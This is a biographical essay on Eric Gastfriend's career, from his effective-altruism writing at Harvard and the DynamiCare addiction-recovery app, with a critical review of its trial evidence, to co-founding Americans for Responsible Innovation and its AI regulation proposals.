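# Eric Gastfriend's career: from an addiction-recovery company to Americans for Responsible Innovation

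## Education, first job and effective altruism at Harvard, 2010 to 2015

Eric Gastfriend is co-founder and executive director of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a Washington nonprofit that lobbies for rules on artificial intelligence. Before that he ran DynamiCare Health, a company he founded with his father in 2016, whose app pays people for staying off drugs, alcohol or tobacco. He published his views on how to do good as a business student, years before he worked on AI policy.

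Gastfriend graduated from Brown University in 2010 with a degree in international relations. He graduated magna cum laude, according to a later speaker biography from the National Alliance, a health-care group. He then spent three years as general manager of Happy Cloud, a video-game start-up, according to *Eric Gastfriend*, a biography from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit for which he later volunteered.

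Happy Cloud sold PC games over the internet at a time when downloading a big one took around six hours. Xconomy's *Happy Cloud Hits the Mainstream, Tries to Make PC Video Games Faster*, published the day the store opened to the American public, described how the company's software cut the wait to a few minutes. The software downloaded the first few moments of a game and made the computer treat the whole game as installed. While the customer played, it worked out which parts to download next. Biographies call this "cloud gaming", a term that usually means running the game on a distant server and streaming it as video. Happy Cloud's games ran on the player's own machine, which the company said avoided the lag and blurring of streamed games.

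Xconomy reported that Happy Cloud had ten employees, half in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and half in Israel. It had raised about $1 million from early investors and offered ten games from three publishers, with whom it split the revenue. Jacob and David Guedalia had founded the company about two years before the launch, and had since sold another of their companies, iSkoot, to Qualcomm. Gastfriend, a recent graduate, spoke to the press for the company. According to a profile of him on Vator, a site for entrepreneurs, he oversaw software and business development and licensed the technology to large publishers such as Warner Bros. He then went to Harvard Business School and earned an MBA in 2015. His published biographies give no reason for the move.

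### Effective altruism and the hunt for bargains

At Harvard, Gastfriend took up effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how money and careers can do the most good. In *What is Going On With Effective Altruism?*, a 2023 article in the student newspaper The Harvard Crimson, Scott and Wall-Feng trace the movement to the early 2010s and the philosopher William MacAskill. Much of its method is asking what would have happened otherwise. For example, someone who joins a soup kitchen with plenty of volunteers adds very little, because another person would have served the same soup. Members also compare problems by how large each one is, how much a given effort would help and how many people already work on it.

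Around 2015 the movement's most practical tool was GiveWell, which investigates charities and recommends a few. For the 2014 giving season, GiveWell's *Our updated top charities* named four: the Against Malaria Foundation, which supplies insecticide-treated bednets; two programmes that treat children for parasitic worms; and GiveDirectly, which gives cash to very poor people. GiveWell expected to direct about $7.5 million to them over four months, not counting grants from Good Ventures, a foundation it advised.

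In February 2015, Gastfriend wrote *You Could be the Warren Buffett of Social Investing* for fellow business students in The Harbus, the business school's student newspaper. The article opens with an investment that pays back sixty times over. He says no such opportunity could be obvious on a stock market, because investors would buy in until the extra return was gone. The investment is nutrition for children in poor countries, to prevent stunting. The Copenhagen Consensus, a think tank that ranks projects by cost and benefit, estimated that each dollar spent yields roughly $60 of net present value (future gains in today's money, less the cost).

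Donors pass this up partly because they have no financial reason to seek the best return. The gain goes to society, through children who become more productive adults, and not to the donor. Gastfriend thinks donors give to whatever moves them, which may have little to do with what works. They also lack information. An investor gets a year-end portfolio statement, while a donor gets a letter about what the charity did, usually with nothing on how people's lives changed and hardly ever a comparison with what would have happened without the gift. He cites a 2010 Hope Consulting survey in which two thirds of donors did no research and 3 percent researched charities' relative performance.

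Gastfriend concludes that if so few people look for bargains, there must be large ones that are easy to find. Warren Buffett started investing in 1950, in a market much cruder than today's, and Gastfriend considers the charity sector of 2015 cruder still. He refers readers to GiveWell's research and puts the cost of saving a life through the Against Malaria Foundation at roughly $3,000. Business Insider reported GiveWell's figure as $3,340 and explained that it is far above the $5 price of a net because most children who sleep under one would not have died of malaria anyway, and some nets go to waste. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities*, last updated in September 2025, now puts the cost per life saved at $3,500 to $5,500 across its four recommended programmes, with the Against Malaria Foundation at the top of that range.

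The comparison with stocks seems right as a diagnosis, because a bad company's shares get cheap, while a bad charity can go on raising money as long as its appeals are touching. It is harder for a donor to act on. Buffett could check every year whether he had been right, but a donor has only somebody's model. A couple of months before the Harbus article, GiveWell called its own cost-effectiveness analyses "non-robust" and said reasonable people could come to very different conclusions about which charity did the most good per dollar. Choosing the highest of several shaky estimates also tends to lead to disappointment, since the top charity probably owes part of its lead to error. Gastfriend had promised his sixtyfold return "in a few years with very little risk". The risk is considerable, and the return would take longer than that, because a child who gets vitamins today will not be a productive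 adult in a few years.

Charitable bargains can run out, too. The Against Malaria Foundation took in more than $10 million on GiveWell's recommendation in 2012 and 2013 and struggled to find places to spend it, so GiveWell stopped recommending further gifts until the foundation had committed most of the money. GiveWell recommended it again in late 2014, with a target of $10 million, half of it from Good Ventures, and thought donations beyond that would likely do more good elsewhere. So charity has something like a market equilibrium, except that the opportunity fills up instead of rising in price. GiveWell had even noticed donors with a motive to understate their interest in a charity, in the hope that someone else would fund it, whereas a stock-picker may hide an interest in order to buy more. A successful investor also has more money for the next investment, which is a large part of how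 Buffett became rich, while a donor who finds a bargain has spent the money.

Gastfriend's main point survives all this, I would say on better evidence than the $60 figure.

GiveWell's best guess was that bednets or deworming did five to ten times as much good per dollar as cash transfers, which it also recommended. If that is even roughly right, donors were tolerating a difference in returns that investors would have removed by moving their money to the better option.

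### The Harvard graduate group

The Harbus article ends with an invitation to the Harvard University Effective Altruism Student Group, which Gastfriend had just co-founded for graduate students from all the university's schools. Undergraduates already had their own group. Gastfriend promised spring talks by Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor, and Derek Parfit, a philosopher at Oxford and Harvard known for work on personal identity and on what people owe to future generations.

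Nir Eyal's *Harvard U Effective Altruism presents* announced the Parfit event for 21 April 2015, a "fireside chat" on personal identity, future generations, ethics and effective altruism. Eyal, an ethicist, would moderate. The graduate and undergraduate groups were jointly sponsoring the event, which was open to the public.

The EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, has a transcript of a different talk by Parfit, which a reader could easily mistake for a record of that evening. In it, Parfit reads out unpublished work, with a handout and no moderator, and one of the organisers commented below the transcript that the talk was given at EAGxOxford, a conference in Oxford. The subjects overlap. Parfit asks, for instance, how a cheap and dirty energy policy can be wrong if the people who later suffer from it would never have existed under a cleaner one.

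In the summer of 2015 Gastfriend added a practical project, the Philanthropy Advisory Fellowship, in which teams of graduate students gave donors free research on where their money would do the most good. Eight fellows worked for three clients that autumn, as Gastfriend reported in *PAF off to a good start* (2016). One team advised a large corporation on setting up a giving programme. Another drew up a strategy for funding research on gene drives, a biotechnology that might eliminate diseases such as malaria. The next semester the fellowship accepted 15 of 27 applicants, to work on sanitation in developing countries, mental health in Africa, Indian education reform and civic technology in the United States. By the standard of Gastfriend's own Harbus article, the results that mattered were how many recommendations clients followed and how much money the fellowship influenced. He planned to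 track both but did not yet have the figures in early 2016.

The group continued after Gastfriend's time as a student. In *A Vision for Harvard EA, 2018–19*, Cullen O'Keefe set out plans as its president. O'Keefe thought the movement's main organisations needed suitable people more than money, so the group should concentrate on helping a few committed students choose careers and spend less effort on pledges to give. It should also lean towards causes that affect the long-term future, without dropping global health or animal welfare. This was a change from telling MBA students about cheap ways to save lives, though O'Keefe had come to the movement through pledge work on global poverty. The plan lists Gastfriend among the people who had most influenced O'Keefe's thinking. It also includes a colleague's praise for gatherings at Gastfriend's, which had a nominal topic and plenty of time to "mill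 about, munch on things" and talk.

The fellowship was still recruiting at about that time, as the dates in the Harvard University Effective Altruism Student Group's *Join the Philanthropy Advisory Fellowship* fit the autumn of 2018. The dates in *Apply for the Agathon Career Fellowship*, a notice for a careers course, also fit that autumn. The same group issued it under a new name that tied the group to Harvard's Graduate School of Arts and Sciences. Scott and Wall-Feng reported that there was still a group at that school in 2023, as well as groups at the College and the law school.

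### Counting living scientists

Gastfriend wrote his other 2015 piece as a volunteer for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tries to steer powerful technologies towards benefit and away from large-scale catastrophe. Gizmodo's *Prominent Scientists Sign Letter of Warning About AI Risks* lists the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and the MIT physicist Max Tegmark among its founders. In early 2015 the institute was best known for an open letter on AI, and Elon Musk gave it $10 million to pass on to researchers, a gift recorded in GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (August 2015). The institute also worked on nuclear weapons.

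Gastfriend's *90% of All the Scientists That Ever Lived Are Alive Today* is about the growth of science in general and does not mention AI risk. The page is undated, but it came out between 10 September 2015, when he consulted a source cited in its bibliography, and 18 November, when Conn (2015) called it "a popular piece" in *FLI November Newsletter*.

The claim in the title goes back to Derek de Solla Price, a founder of the statistical study of science, who in 1961 put the share at 80 to 90 percent. Price also believed that growth was about to level off. Gastfriend wanted to know whether it had, and collected three sets of figures:

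- **Doctorates.** He used data from the United States, Britain, Australia, India and China. American numbers grew exponentially until 1971 and then flattened, but China took up the slack from the 1980s. The combined total has doubled about every 18 years since 1961, against Price's 15.
- **Patents.** Grants worldwide doubled about every 19 years over the same period, with dips for the world wars and for the Soviet collapse.
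- **Papers.** Here he relied on a study by Lutz Bornmann and Rüdiger Mutz, who found annual output doubling every 9 years in the second half of the twentieth century.

Gastfriend estimated the number of living scientists from the number of doctorates by assuming that everyone earns the degree at 27 and dies at 80. Under these assumptions, only those who graduated from 1959 to 2012 are alive, and they make up 90 percent of the total since 1900.

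A short calculation gives nearly the same answer. If the number of new doctorates doubles every T years, and always has, the total ever awarded also doubles every T years. Suppose a scientist lives L years after the degree, here 80 − 27 = 53. Everyone who had a doctorate L years ago is now dead, and they make up 2^(−L/T) of today's total, so the share alive is 1 − 2^(−L/T). With L = 53 and T = 18, that is about 87 percent. The remaining gap arises because Gastfriend's count leaves out everybody before 1900, and because growth before 1961 was faster, with Price's doubling time of 15 years. With both adjustments the formula gives just under 90 percent.

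As long as growth stays steady and lifespans do not change, the formula gives the same share in 1800, 1961 and 2015, so the 90 percent figure reflects the growth rate and does not show that the present is unusual. The data are also incomplete. For most countries other than the United States, Gastfriend had figures only from 1999 and drew a straight line back to the first doctorate. He expected this to matter little, because those countries awarded relatively few doctorates in 1999. Leaving out Germany, France and the Soviet Union probably matters more, since all three trained many scientists who had died by 2015, and including them could lower the share.

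One of two objections Gastfriend takes up is that science is getting harder because earlier generations made the easy discoveries. He agrees, but replies that discoveries lead to other discoveries: better statistics improve machine learning, which then helps biologists. He speaks of a "million-fold multiplier" because a small advance today reaches so many other scientists. He offers no measurement to support that number, and his three indicators are counts of people, patents and papers, so they cannot show whether knowledge itself is growing exponentially.

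The other objection is that standards have fallen. He supposes that two thirds of published findings could be replicated in 1900 and only one third can now. By his count, papers double every 15 years, or about seven times in a century, so halving the quality cancels one doubling and leaves six. The 15 years is a mistake, because his earlier result for papers was 9 years and 15 was Price's figure for scientists. The error understates his case, since faster doubling would leave more growth after the same loss of quality. His reply depends on quality having halved only once. If it kept halving at regular intervals, good science would grow at a lower rate.

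In April 2017, when Gastfriend was already running DynamiCare, Reddit users picked up the paper. It quickly became the most read article on the Future of Life Institute's site, according to the institute's *FLI April, 2017 Newsletter* (2017).

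## DynamiCare Health, 2016 to 2023

Eric Gastfriend and his father, the addiction psychiatrist David Gastfriend, founded DynamiCare Health in Boston in 2016, a year after Eric's Harvard MBA. In a 2019 interview with VatorNews, Eric said his father had told him of effective, tested ways to address the opioid epidemic that "aren't being used", and that he "realized that we had the opportunity to change that". His Harbus article had made a similar point about charity.

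Eric was chief executive and handled strategy, operations and fundraising, according to DynamiCare Health's *Our Story*. He told VatorNews that he loved coding but hated debugging, so he had decided the business side of technology suited him better. David, the chief medical officer, had directed addiction research at Massachusetts General Hospital and then worked at the drug company Alkermes on Vivitrol, an addiction medicine. The company's stated mission was to help one million people overcome addiction.

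### Contingency management

The Gastfriends had in mind contingency management, a treatment that gives patients small, prompt rewards for behaviour that staff can verify, such as a negative drug test or a kept appointment. It relies on people's tendency to repeat behaviour that is rewarded. A clinic may give vouchers or money, or let patients draw from a bowl of prizes.

The evidence for contingency management is strong, especially for cocaine and methamphetamine addiction, which have no approved medicine. *Digitally delivered contingency management during methadone treatment* (Alexander, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) cites a meta-analysis of 157 clinical trials in which contingency management was the only treatment associated with lower cocaine use on urine tests. Chang and colleagues (2026), who studied DynamiCare in primary care, call it the best-supported treatment for methamphetamine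 use disorder. It also seems to be good value. A DynamiCare Health press release (2022) quotes an estimate that each dollar spent on it for pregnant smokers brings society $48 in benefits. Gastfriend had once promised his fellow students a similar return, $60, from child nutrition.

Even so, fewer than 10 percent of American methadone programmes use it, according to Alexander and colleagues. Many clinics do not know the method well. Those that do need staff time to test patients often, track what each one has earned and pay it out. They also need money for the rewards, which insurers have mostly not supplied. In *Digital Contingency Management for Substance Use Disorder Treatment*, Zhang and Hardcastle (2025) note that most state Medicaid programmes (public insurance for people on low incomes) have no billing code for contingency management. Federal anti-kickback rules are another obstacle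 because they can penalise giving patients money.

Software can do much of the staff's work. DeFulio, Furgeson and colleagues (2021) wrote in *A Smartphone-Smartcard Platform for Implementing Contingency Management in Buprenorphine Maintenance Patients* that delivering contingency management by phone removes all the usual barriers except cost. DynamiCare therefore still had to persuade somebody to pay for it.

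### How the app works

A patient in treatment for alcohol use disorder gets a smartphone app, a breathalyser that connects to the phone, and a debit card. The app requests breath tests at random times, and the phone's camera records the patient taking each test so that a sober friend cannot take it instead. In the first trial with alcohol patients, a test counted only if the patient took it within 60 minutes of the request.

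For other drugs, the patient uses a saliva swab, which takes two to five minutes. In the methadone trial that Alexander and colleagues describe, the patient films the whole process and takes a close-up photo of the result. A DynamiCare employee checks both, and the app then calculates the reward and loads it onto the card. The card does not work in bars or liquor stores, and DynamiCare said when it announced its alcohol product that the card also blocks cash withdrawals.

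As a patient's run of negative tests grows, each new one pays more, but tests are requested less often. In the methadone trial the two changes roughly cancel out, so a patient who stays off cocaine and opioids earns about $10.50 a week throughout. The alcohol trial added an element of chance by awarding between one and ten "coins" for a negative test, each worth a random amount from nothing to $50, with an average of $1.

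Patients can also earn money for going to appointments, which the app verifies from the phone's location, and for short lessons in cognitive behavioural therapy on handling stress, triggers and cravings. *Use of Digital Health and Digital Therapeutics to Treat SUD* (Sawyer-Morris, Wilde and colleagues, 2023) reports that a recovery coach is available by text on weekdays and by phone or video once a week. Gastfriend told the trade magazine Managed Healthcare Executive, in *AUD Therapy Wins FDA's Breakthrough Device Designation*, that the money gets people abstinent early and keeps them in treatment, and the therapy teaches skills for the long term.

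The usual maximum was $100 a month. Researchers often set their own limits, such as $600 over 90 days in the alcohol trial and $1,066 over 48 weeks in the methadone trial.

### Studies of the app

Most trials of contingency management took place in clinics, with staff present. Their results make it likely that an app could work, but a patient using an app is alone at home with a swab and a phone, and some patients will never take the first test.

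Two pilots without a control group tested whether patients could manage the app, and they had very different results. In DeFulio, Brown and colleagues' *Feasibility, Acceptability, and Preliminary Efficacy of a Smartphone-Based Contingency Management Intervention*, 20 people used it for 12 weeks to support treatment with buprenorphine, a medicine for opioid addiction. They confirmed each day's dose by filming themselves or by letting the phone record their visit to the clinic. The researchers could confirm 76 percent of doses. All 20 people stayed in treatment, but with no comparison group, we can't know how many would have stayed without the app.

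The methamphetamine pilot went much worse. *Feasibility, Engagement, and Usability of a Remote, Smartphone-Based Contingency Management Program* (Hallgren, Duncan and colleagues, 2023) reports on 28 patients enrolled in Washington state, most of whom had severe methamphetamine use disorder and other psychiatric conditions. Each patient had to complete two video calls and two practice tests before the main rewards could start. Only 15 did so, taking 34 days on average. Those 15 completed about a third of the tests the app requested. On average, 12 percent of requested tests confirmed abstinence, though one patient passed nearly all of them.

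Still, no patient who answered the questionnaire rated the program badly. Hallgren and colleagues suggest simpler enrolment, larger rewards and more human contact. They had used a shortened version of the program and sent the debit cards by post. DynamiCare usually has the clinic hand over the card at referral, so the regular version might have lost fewer people at the start. The pilot had only 15 participants and was not designed to establish whether the app reduces methamphetamine use. It shows that sending everything to the patient's phone can create a new barrier while removing the old ones.

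#### Comparisons without random assignment

To find out whether the app helps, DeFulio, Furgeson and colleagues studied 124 people in Cincinnati who were taking buprenorphine and also had a cocaine or methamphetamine problem. Half had used the app at a clinic run by a company called BrightView. The researchers then used the records of another BrightView clinic in the city, which did not offer the app, to match each user with a similar patient. They followed both groups over four 30-day periods.

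App users kept more of their appointments. They also had more urine tests that showed the prescribed medicine and no illicit drugs, and this difference was statistically significant in the third and fourth months. Both groups got worse over time, but the control group got worse faster.

This was not a randomised trial. The app users had chosen to enrol, and people who volunteer for a program that pays them to stay off drugs may be more determined to do so than the average patient. At the start, 74 percent of app users had a cocaine diagnosis, compared with 48 percent of controls. The researchers adjusted for that difference but could not adjust for determination, and they named self-selection as the most important limitation. Two of them had worked as paid consultants for DynamiCare, and a third was a BrightView employee.

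An earlier paper on BrightView patients found app users 2.2 times as likely to test negative, as Valentino reported in *Studies Show Contingency Management Results Improved When Augmented by App*. It compared them with patients at a nearby clinic, again without random assignment, according to Recovery Research Institute's *Automated contingency management using smartphones may reduce barriers*. Staff called the extra work "negligible", which supports the case for automation. Valentino gives the number of patients as 108, and DeFulio, Furgeson and colleagues drew their app users from a group of 108 enrolled at BrightView. The two papers therefore probably share many patients, and it would be a mistake to count them as separate confirmations.

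Zhang and Hardcastle ran a longer study, also around Cincinnati, in which patients could earn rewards for 12 months. Intake staff alternated between patients. They described the project to one and put that person in the app group if he or she agreed, then put the next in the control group without mentioning it. This is better than letting patients pick a clinic, but the control group still included people who would have declined to join the project, and the app group did not.

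The researchers then matched the groups on sex, race, relationship status and insurance, which left 66 app users and 59 controls. App users passed 92 percent of their urine tests, compared with 85 percent for the controls, and kept 69 percent of their appointments, compared with 50 percent.

The attendance result is weaker than it looks. Before matching, the printed attendance averages were close, at 65 percent for the 74 app users and 62 percent for the 119 controls. The gap grew to 19 points when matching removed 60 controls, all of whom, judging by the tables, had an unknown relationship status. If the averages are right, those 60 people had kept about three quarters of their appointments, so most of the gap comes from dropping good attenders with incomplete records. The abstinence result is more believable because its gap barely changed, from 6 points before matching to 7 after. Zhang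 and Hardcastle did not follow patients after the payments stopped, so they could not tell whether the gains lasted.

#### Randomised trials

Researchers from Johns Hopkins University tested the app with 61 outpatients in treatment for alcohol use disorder in the Boston and Cape Cod area. They randomly assigned 29 to get the app for 90 days and 32 to go without it, so patients did not choose whether to use it. The Recovery Research Institute's *Technology-enhanced contingency management* gives an independent account of the trial. Monthly assessments confirmed abstinence 33 percent of the time in the app group and 16 percent in the control group.

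DynamiCare described this as an abstinence rate "twice as high as controls". But the researchers counted every missed assessment as a failure to confirm abstinence, and patients missed most of them. The app group completed 41 percent and the control group 23 percent. Dividing the rates of confirmed abstinence by these completion rates shows that about 80 percent of completed assessments confirmed abstinence in the app group, compared with about 70 percent in the control group. Most of the doubling therefore comes from app users completing more assessments. They may have done so because they were doing better, since people who relapse tend to stay away, but the data are not enough to establish this.

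DynamiCare also said that app users were eight times as likely to remain in treatment past 90 days. More of them were still in treatment at that point, but the two groups had attended treatment for a similar number of days. The Recovery Research Institute concluded that the sample was too small, and the follow-up too poor, to attribute the difference in abstinence to the app.

Valentino also reported a University of Vermont study of 60 pregnant smokers, in which women with the app were 2.8 times as likely to quit by the end of pregnancy. David Gastfriend called this study, the alcohol trial and the earlier BrightView paper "robust". That word is too strong for two small pilots and a comparison between clinics, although all three results are in the same direction.

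The methadone trial should be a much better test. Alexander and colleagues planned to enrol 240 people in Baltimore who use both cocaine and opioids, and to randomly assign them to ordinary methadone treatment alone or with the app for 48 weeks. The main outcome is how long they stay in treatment, which the researchers can measure from clinic records even for people who stop answering them. Recruitment was slow at first, and the team expanded from two clinics to four. Their 2025 paper is a protocol and has no results.

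Evidence on similar apps has the same weakness. In *Smartphone App–Based Contingency Management and Opioid Use Disorder Treatment Outcomes*, Marino, Karns-Wright and colleagues (2024) followed 600 patients who were offered another company's reward app. Those who used it stayed in treatment longer and reported fewer days of opioid use, but they too had chosen to use it. In *Digital mental health tools for use by individuals in opioid use recovery*, D'Arcey, Zedan and colleagues (2026) called the evidence that digital tools work for opioid addiction "mixed and nascent", based on a search that ended in January 2023.

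Contingency management works, then, and DynamiCare's app probably helps patients who manage to get started with it. How much it helps is still unclear.

### Investors, insurers and a rival's bankruptcy

By 2020 the company had won more than $3 million in awards and grants and was working with over a dozen insurers, employers and health systems, according to the National Alliance. Idealist's *DynamiCare Health*, a company profile on a jobs site, also lists more than $4 million from investors and three grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). In a later profile, written while Gastfriend was still chief executive, DynamiCare reported totals of over $6 million in equity and $5 million in grants and prizes, with four NIH grants. Patrick Kennedy, a former congressman, was an investor and adviser.

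Nearly half the money came from grants and prizes, which do not dilute the founders' ownership. One prize was the Ohio Opioid Technology Challenge, and a grant from it to DynamiCare and BrightView paid for the 124-person comparison. The company also won Harvard Business School's alumni new venture competition in 2018.

DynamiCare's partners included Horizon Blue Cross Blue Shield of New Jersey, Harvard Pilgrim Health Care and Vermont's Medicaid programme, so some insurers supported a treatment that most would not reimburse. The company's profiles do not give the number of people who had used the app, which is needed to judge progress towards a million.

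In 2023 a large rival went bankrupt. VentureFizz's *Episode 293*, a podcast with Gastfriend, describes the company as his biggest competitor, says it was publicly listed, and raises the question of whether its collapse might be an opportunity for DynamiCare. It does not name the competitor, but the description fits Pear Therapeutics, which had two addiction apps authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). If it was Pear, the bankruptcy was a worrying sign for DynamiCare, because Pear had failed despite already having the FDA authorisation that DynamiCare was still seeking.

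### Two Breakthrough Device designations

The FDA gave DynamiCare Breakthrough Device designations for both smoking during pregnancy and alcohol use disorder, though sources disagree about which of the two received it. DynamiCare announced the first on 22 February 2022, for DCH-001, which treats smoking during pregnancy. It announced the second on 28 March 2023, for DCH-002, which treats alcohol use disorder. The second announcement is dated 28 March 2022, but the year is a misprint. DynamiCare's list of press releases gives the year as 2023, and HLTH's *DynamiCare Health achieves second FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2023) appeared on 29 March 2023.

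The designation speeds up the FDA's review of a promising device for a serious condition, but it is not an approval. In its announcements, DynamiCare described what the products could do "if approved" or once "cleared by the FDA for marketing". Sawyer-Morris and colleagues mention only the pregnancy designation and mistakenly treat it as an approval, which equates DynamiCare's regulatory status with Pear's.

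The designations also rested on thin evidence. The one for alcohol drew on the 61-person trial, and the one for smoking on the Vermont pilot. This is understandable, since the programme is meant to help promising devices while companies gather better data. A 12-month randomised trial of the alcohol product, funded by a $1.6 million NIH grant to DynamiCare, was under way at several sites in March 2023.

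Gastfriend told Managed Healthcare Executive that the designation would give the company credibility with insurers and clinics. A bill then before Congress would have required Medicare, the public insurance for older Americans, to cover breakthrough devices for four years. He said such a law would be "enormously helpful".

### The handover

Gastfriend was still chief executive when DynamiCare announced the alcohol designation on 28 March 2023. The VentureFizz podcast, which calls the designation recent, also describes him as chief executive. Kelley Bowker, previously the company's vice president of growth, took over later that year. DynamiCare Health's *Our Leadership* dates the change to 2023 but doesn't give the month.

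Gastfriend seems to have become president before leaving DynamiCare. Behavioral Health Tech's *Eric Gastfriend, MBA*, a speaker page for a 2023 conference, has the title "Co-Founder & President" above an older biography that still lists him as chief executive. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Team* lists him as the company's former "CEO & President". The change of chief executive therefore falls between the end of March and the end of December 2023, the year he co-founded ARI. DynamiCare's leadership page gives no reason for the change.

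David Gastfriend stayed on as chief medical officer, and Eric kept a seat on the board, according to his ARI biography. The company continued to receive federal money without Eric in charge, including $1,076,018 in 2024 for a trial with people addicted to stimulants. NIH's grant record, *Decentralized clinical trial of contingency management digital therapeutic* (2024), still lists the lack of reimbursement as a chief obstacle to the treatment.

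## Founding Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2023 to March 2024

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within a year AI was one of the most discussed topics in Congress. In September 2023, senators met technology executives and researchers at a closed "AI Insight Forum". Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed requiring companies to get a government licence to work on advanced AI. Several new AI policy groups opened in Washington around the same time, most with ties to effective altruism, the movement Gastfriend had taken up at Harvard.

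On 20 October 2023, Matsakis (2023) revealed in the Semafor article *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* that Gastfriend had co-founded one of these groups, ARI. The article did not name the other founder. It quoted a job listing in which ARI said it planned to "become one of the major players influencing AI policy". ARI repeated the goal in a later job advert (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2024), when it called itself small and hoped to have eight to ten staff by the end of the year. Matsakis also described Gastfriend as still running DynamiCare with his father. If that was up to date, he started ARI before he had fully left the company.

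### Who paid for it

Gastfriend told Matsakis that he was funding the whole project himself, which set ARI apart from the other new groups. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy got its money from Rethink Priorities, a think tank that had received $2.7 million from Open Philanthropy to study AI governance. Open Philanthropy is funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute had started with money from anonymous donors in technology and finance.

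When ARI launched publicly on 6 March 2024, Axios' *New approach to regulating AI* named Gastfriend and his co-founder, the former congressman Brad Carson, as ARI's seed funders.

The two reports are more than four months apart, and most likely both were right when they came out. Gastfriend paid at first, and Carson put in money before the launch. The reports conflict only if Carson had already contributed by 20 October. The founders do not seem to have published the amounts or the dates, so it is hard to tell whether he had.

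Carson and Gastfriend (2024) wrote in *Announcing Americans for Responsible Innovation* that ARI's money came from individuals who shared their concern, and that ARI took none from industry "to avoid conflicts of interest". This is consistent with both reports. They also asked readers to donate, so they evidently did not plan to remain the only funders.

### Brad Carson

Carson represented eastern Oklahoma in Congress from 2001 to 2005 as a moderate Democrat and lost a Senate race in 2004. He later ran the Cherokee Nation's businesses and served in Iraq as a Navy intelligence officer, according to Roll Call's *Brad Carson’s latest role puts him in the fight over AI* (2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Brad Carson* lists his government posts as general counsel of the Army, under secretary of the Army and, from 2015, acting under secretary of defense for personnel and readiness.

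Brad Carson became president of the University of Tulsa in 2021 and co-founded ARI while he had that job. He was president of both for well over a year, until he left Tulsa on 31 May 2025. NonDoc (2025) reported that he called AI "the most important issue confronting the world today" when he left. Gastfriend was ARI's executive director and presumably did most of the daily management.

Carson has explained several times why he got involved. He told Axios that as under secretary of the Army he had realised AI would revolutionise warfare. After ChatGPT came out, he decided that lawmakers and regulators also needed advice on AI's effects on civilian life, from a bipartisan team independent of Silicon Valley. In Coruzant Technologies' *Brad Carson Podcast Transcript*, recorded after he left Tulsa, he also cited what he had seen in higher education and the example of social media. He said people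 had come to doubt whether social media was good for them on balance, especially for the young, and he wanted to help shape AI before the same thing happened.

Gastfriend seems to have published no account of why he turned to AI policy. His ARI biography mentions DynamiCare and AI policy without connecting them. The launch statement describes the two founders together, as "a former member of Congress and health tech startup founder" who recognise the risks of a technology with civilian and military uses. There also seems to be no public account of how they met. Gastfriend had volunteered for the Future of Life Institute in 2015, so he had been around people who worried about AI for at least eight years, but he has not publicly given that as his reason.

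### Five proposals from other industries

ARI argued that the government could regulate Silicon Valley's products by adapting the tools it already used for other risky industries. This was a reply to Silicon Valley's frequent complaint that Washington did not know how to regulate them. Carson told Axios that drugs, aeroplanes, banks and nuclear plants all have different rules, but that "the regulatory toolkit of government is adaptable". ARI launched with five proposals of this kind.

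One was an AI Auditing Oversight Board, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Congress created the accounting board in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after the collapse of Enron and WorldCom, whose auditors had approved their accounts. Publicly traded companies must hire an outside auditor. The board registers the auditing firms, sets standards for their work, inspects them and can penalise those that do it badly. An AI version would do the same for firms that audit AI systems. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency, also discussed the accounting board as a model for AI in *Financial Assurance*. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024) argues for a permanent board that keeps updating its standards, on the grounds that a growing number of inconsistent standards would be "actively harmful".

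The comparison with accounting is weakest on existing rules. Accountants have detailed rules for correct accounts, and the law requires companies to be audited. AI had little of either in March 2024, so the board would have had few audits to oversee until the law required them.

ARI also wanted more money for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that develops measurements, tests and guidance, which companies mostly adopt by choice. NIST was to house a new AI Safety Institute, and in a letter published by the Office of Senator Todd Young, senators asked for $10 million to set it up. The Commerce Department faced budget cuts instead. On the day ARI launched, The Washington Post ran an article on NIST's crumbling offices. ARI and its allies cited the article the next month in a letter to Congress, published by the Federation of American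 Scientists (2024).

According to *Leading Technology Advocacy Organizations Urge Congress to Support NIST Funding Request* (Gastfriend, 2024), more than 90 organisations, companies and universities backed the letter. ARI refused money from industry but still campaigned alongside it when they wanted the same thing. BSA, a trade association for software companies, was one of the groups that led the letter with ARI.

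Axios reported that more funding would probably make NIST the leading federal AI regulator, although NIST does not regulate. In the ARI policy memo *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database*, Robusto (2025) treats NIST's lack of regulatory power as an advantage, since companies are more willing to share information with an agency that cannot punish them.

ARI modeled its proposed AI Suppliers Group on the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The United States, the Soviet Union and five other countries formed that group in the 1970s, after India tested a nuclear device with the help of technology it had imported for peaceful use. Its members agree on a list of sensitive materials and equipment and on conditions for exporting them, which each government applies through its own laws. ARI wanted the United States to lead a similar group of democracies that would coordinate the AI supply chain. Without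 coordination, a buyer refused by one country can buy from another. The obvious things to coordinate are advanced chips and the machines that make them, which come from a handful of countries.

The nuclear group includes Russia and China, so it is partly an agreement between rivals not to spread a dangerous technology. A group of friendly democracies would instead be trying to keep technology from their rivals. That is probably easier to set up, but it gives the rivals a strong reason to build their own.

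Export controls on chips also have a gap, because a customer abroad can rent the same chips over the internet. To address this, ARI proposed "Know Your Customer" rules like those that require banks to verify who their clients are and watch for signs of money laundering. Cloud companies would have to run similar checks on people who use their computers to train AI models.

The Commerce Department had proposed a similar policy five weeks earlier, so ARI was backing something already on its way. To stop foreign hackers, the proposed rule would have required American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to check their customers' identities and file reports (Rapa and Evans, 2024, *U.S. Department of Commerce Publishes Proposed Rule*). The government would also have learned when foreigners used American cloud services to train powerful AI models (Allison and Triolo, 2024, *Know-Your-Customer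 Is Coming for the Cloud*). The checks would not limit access by themselves, although Axios wrote that they would "limit who can use U.S. cloud resources". The government would also have to decide whom the companies should turn away.

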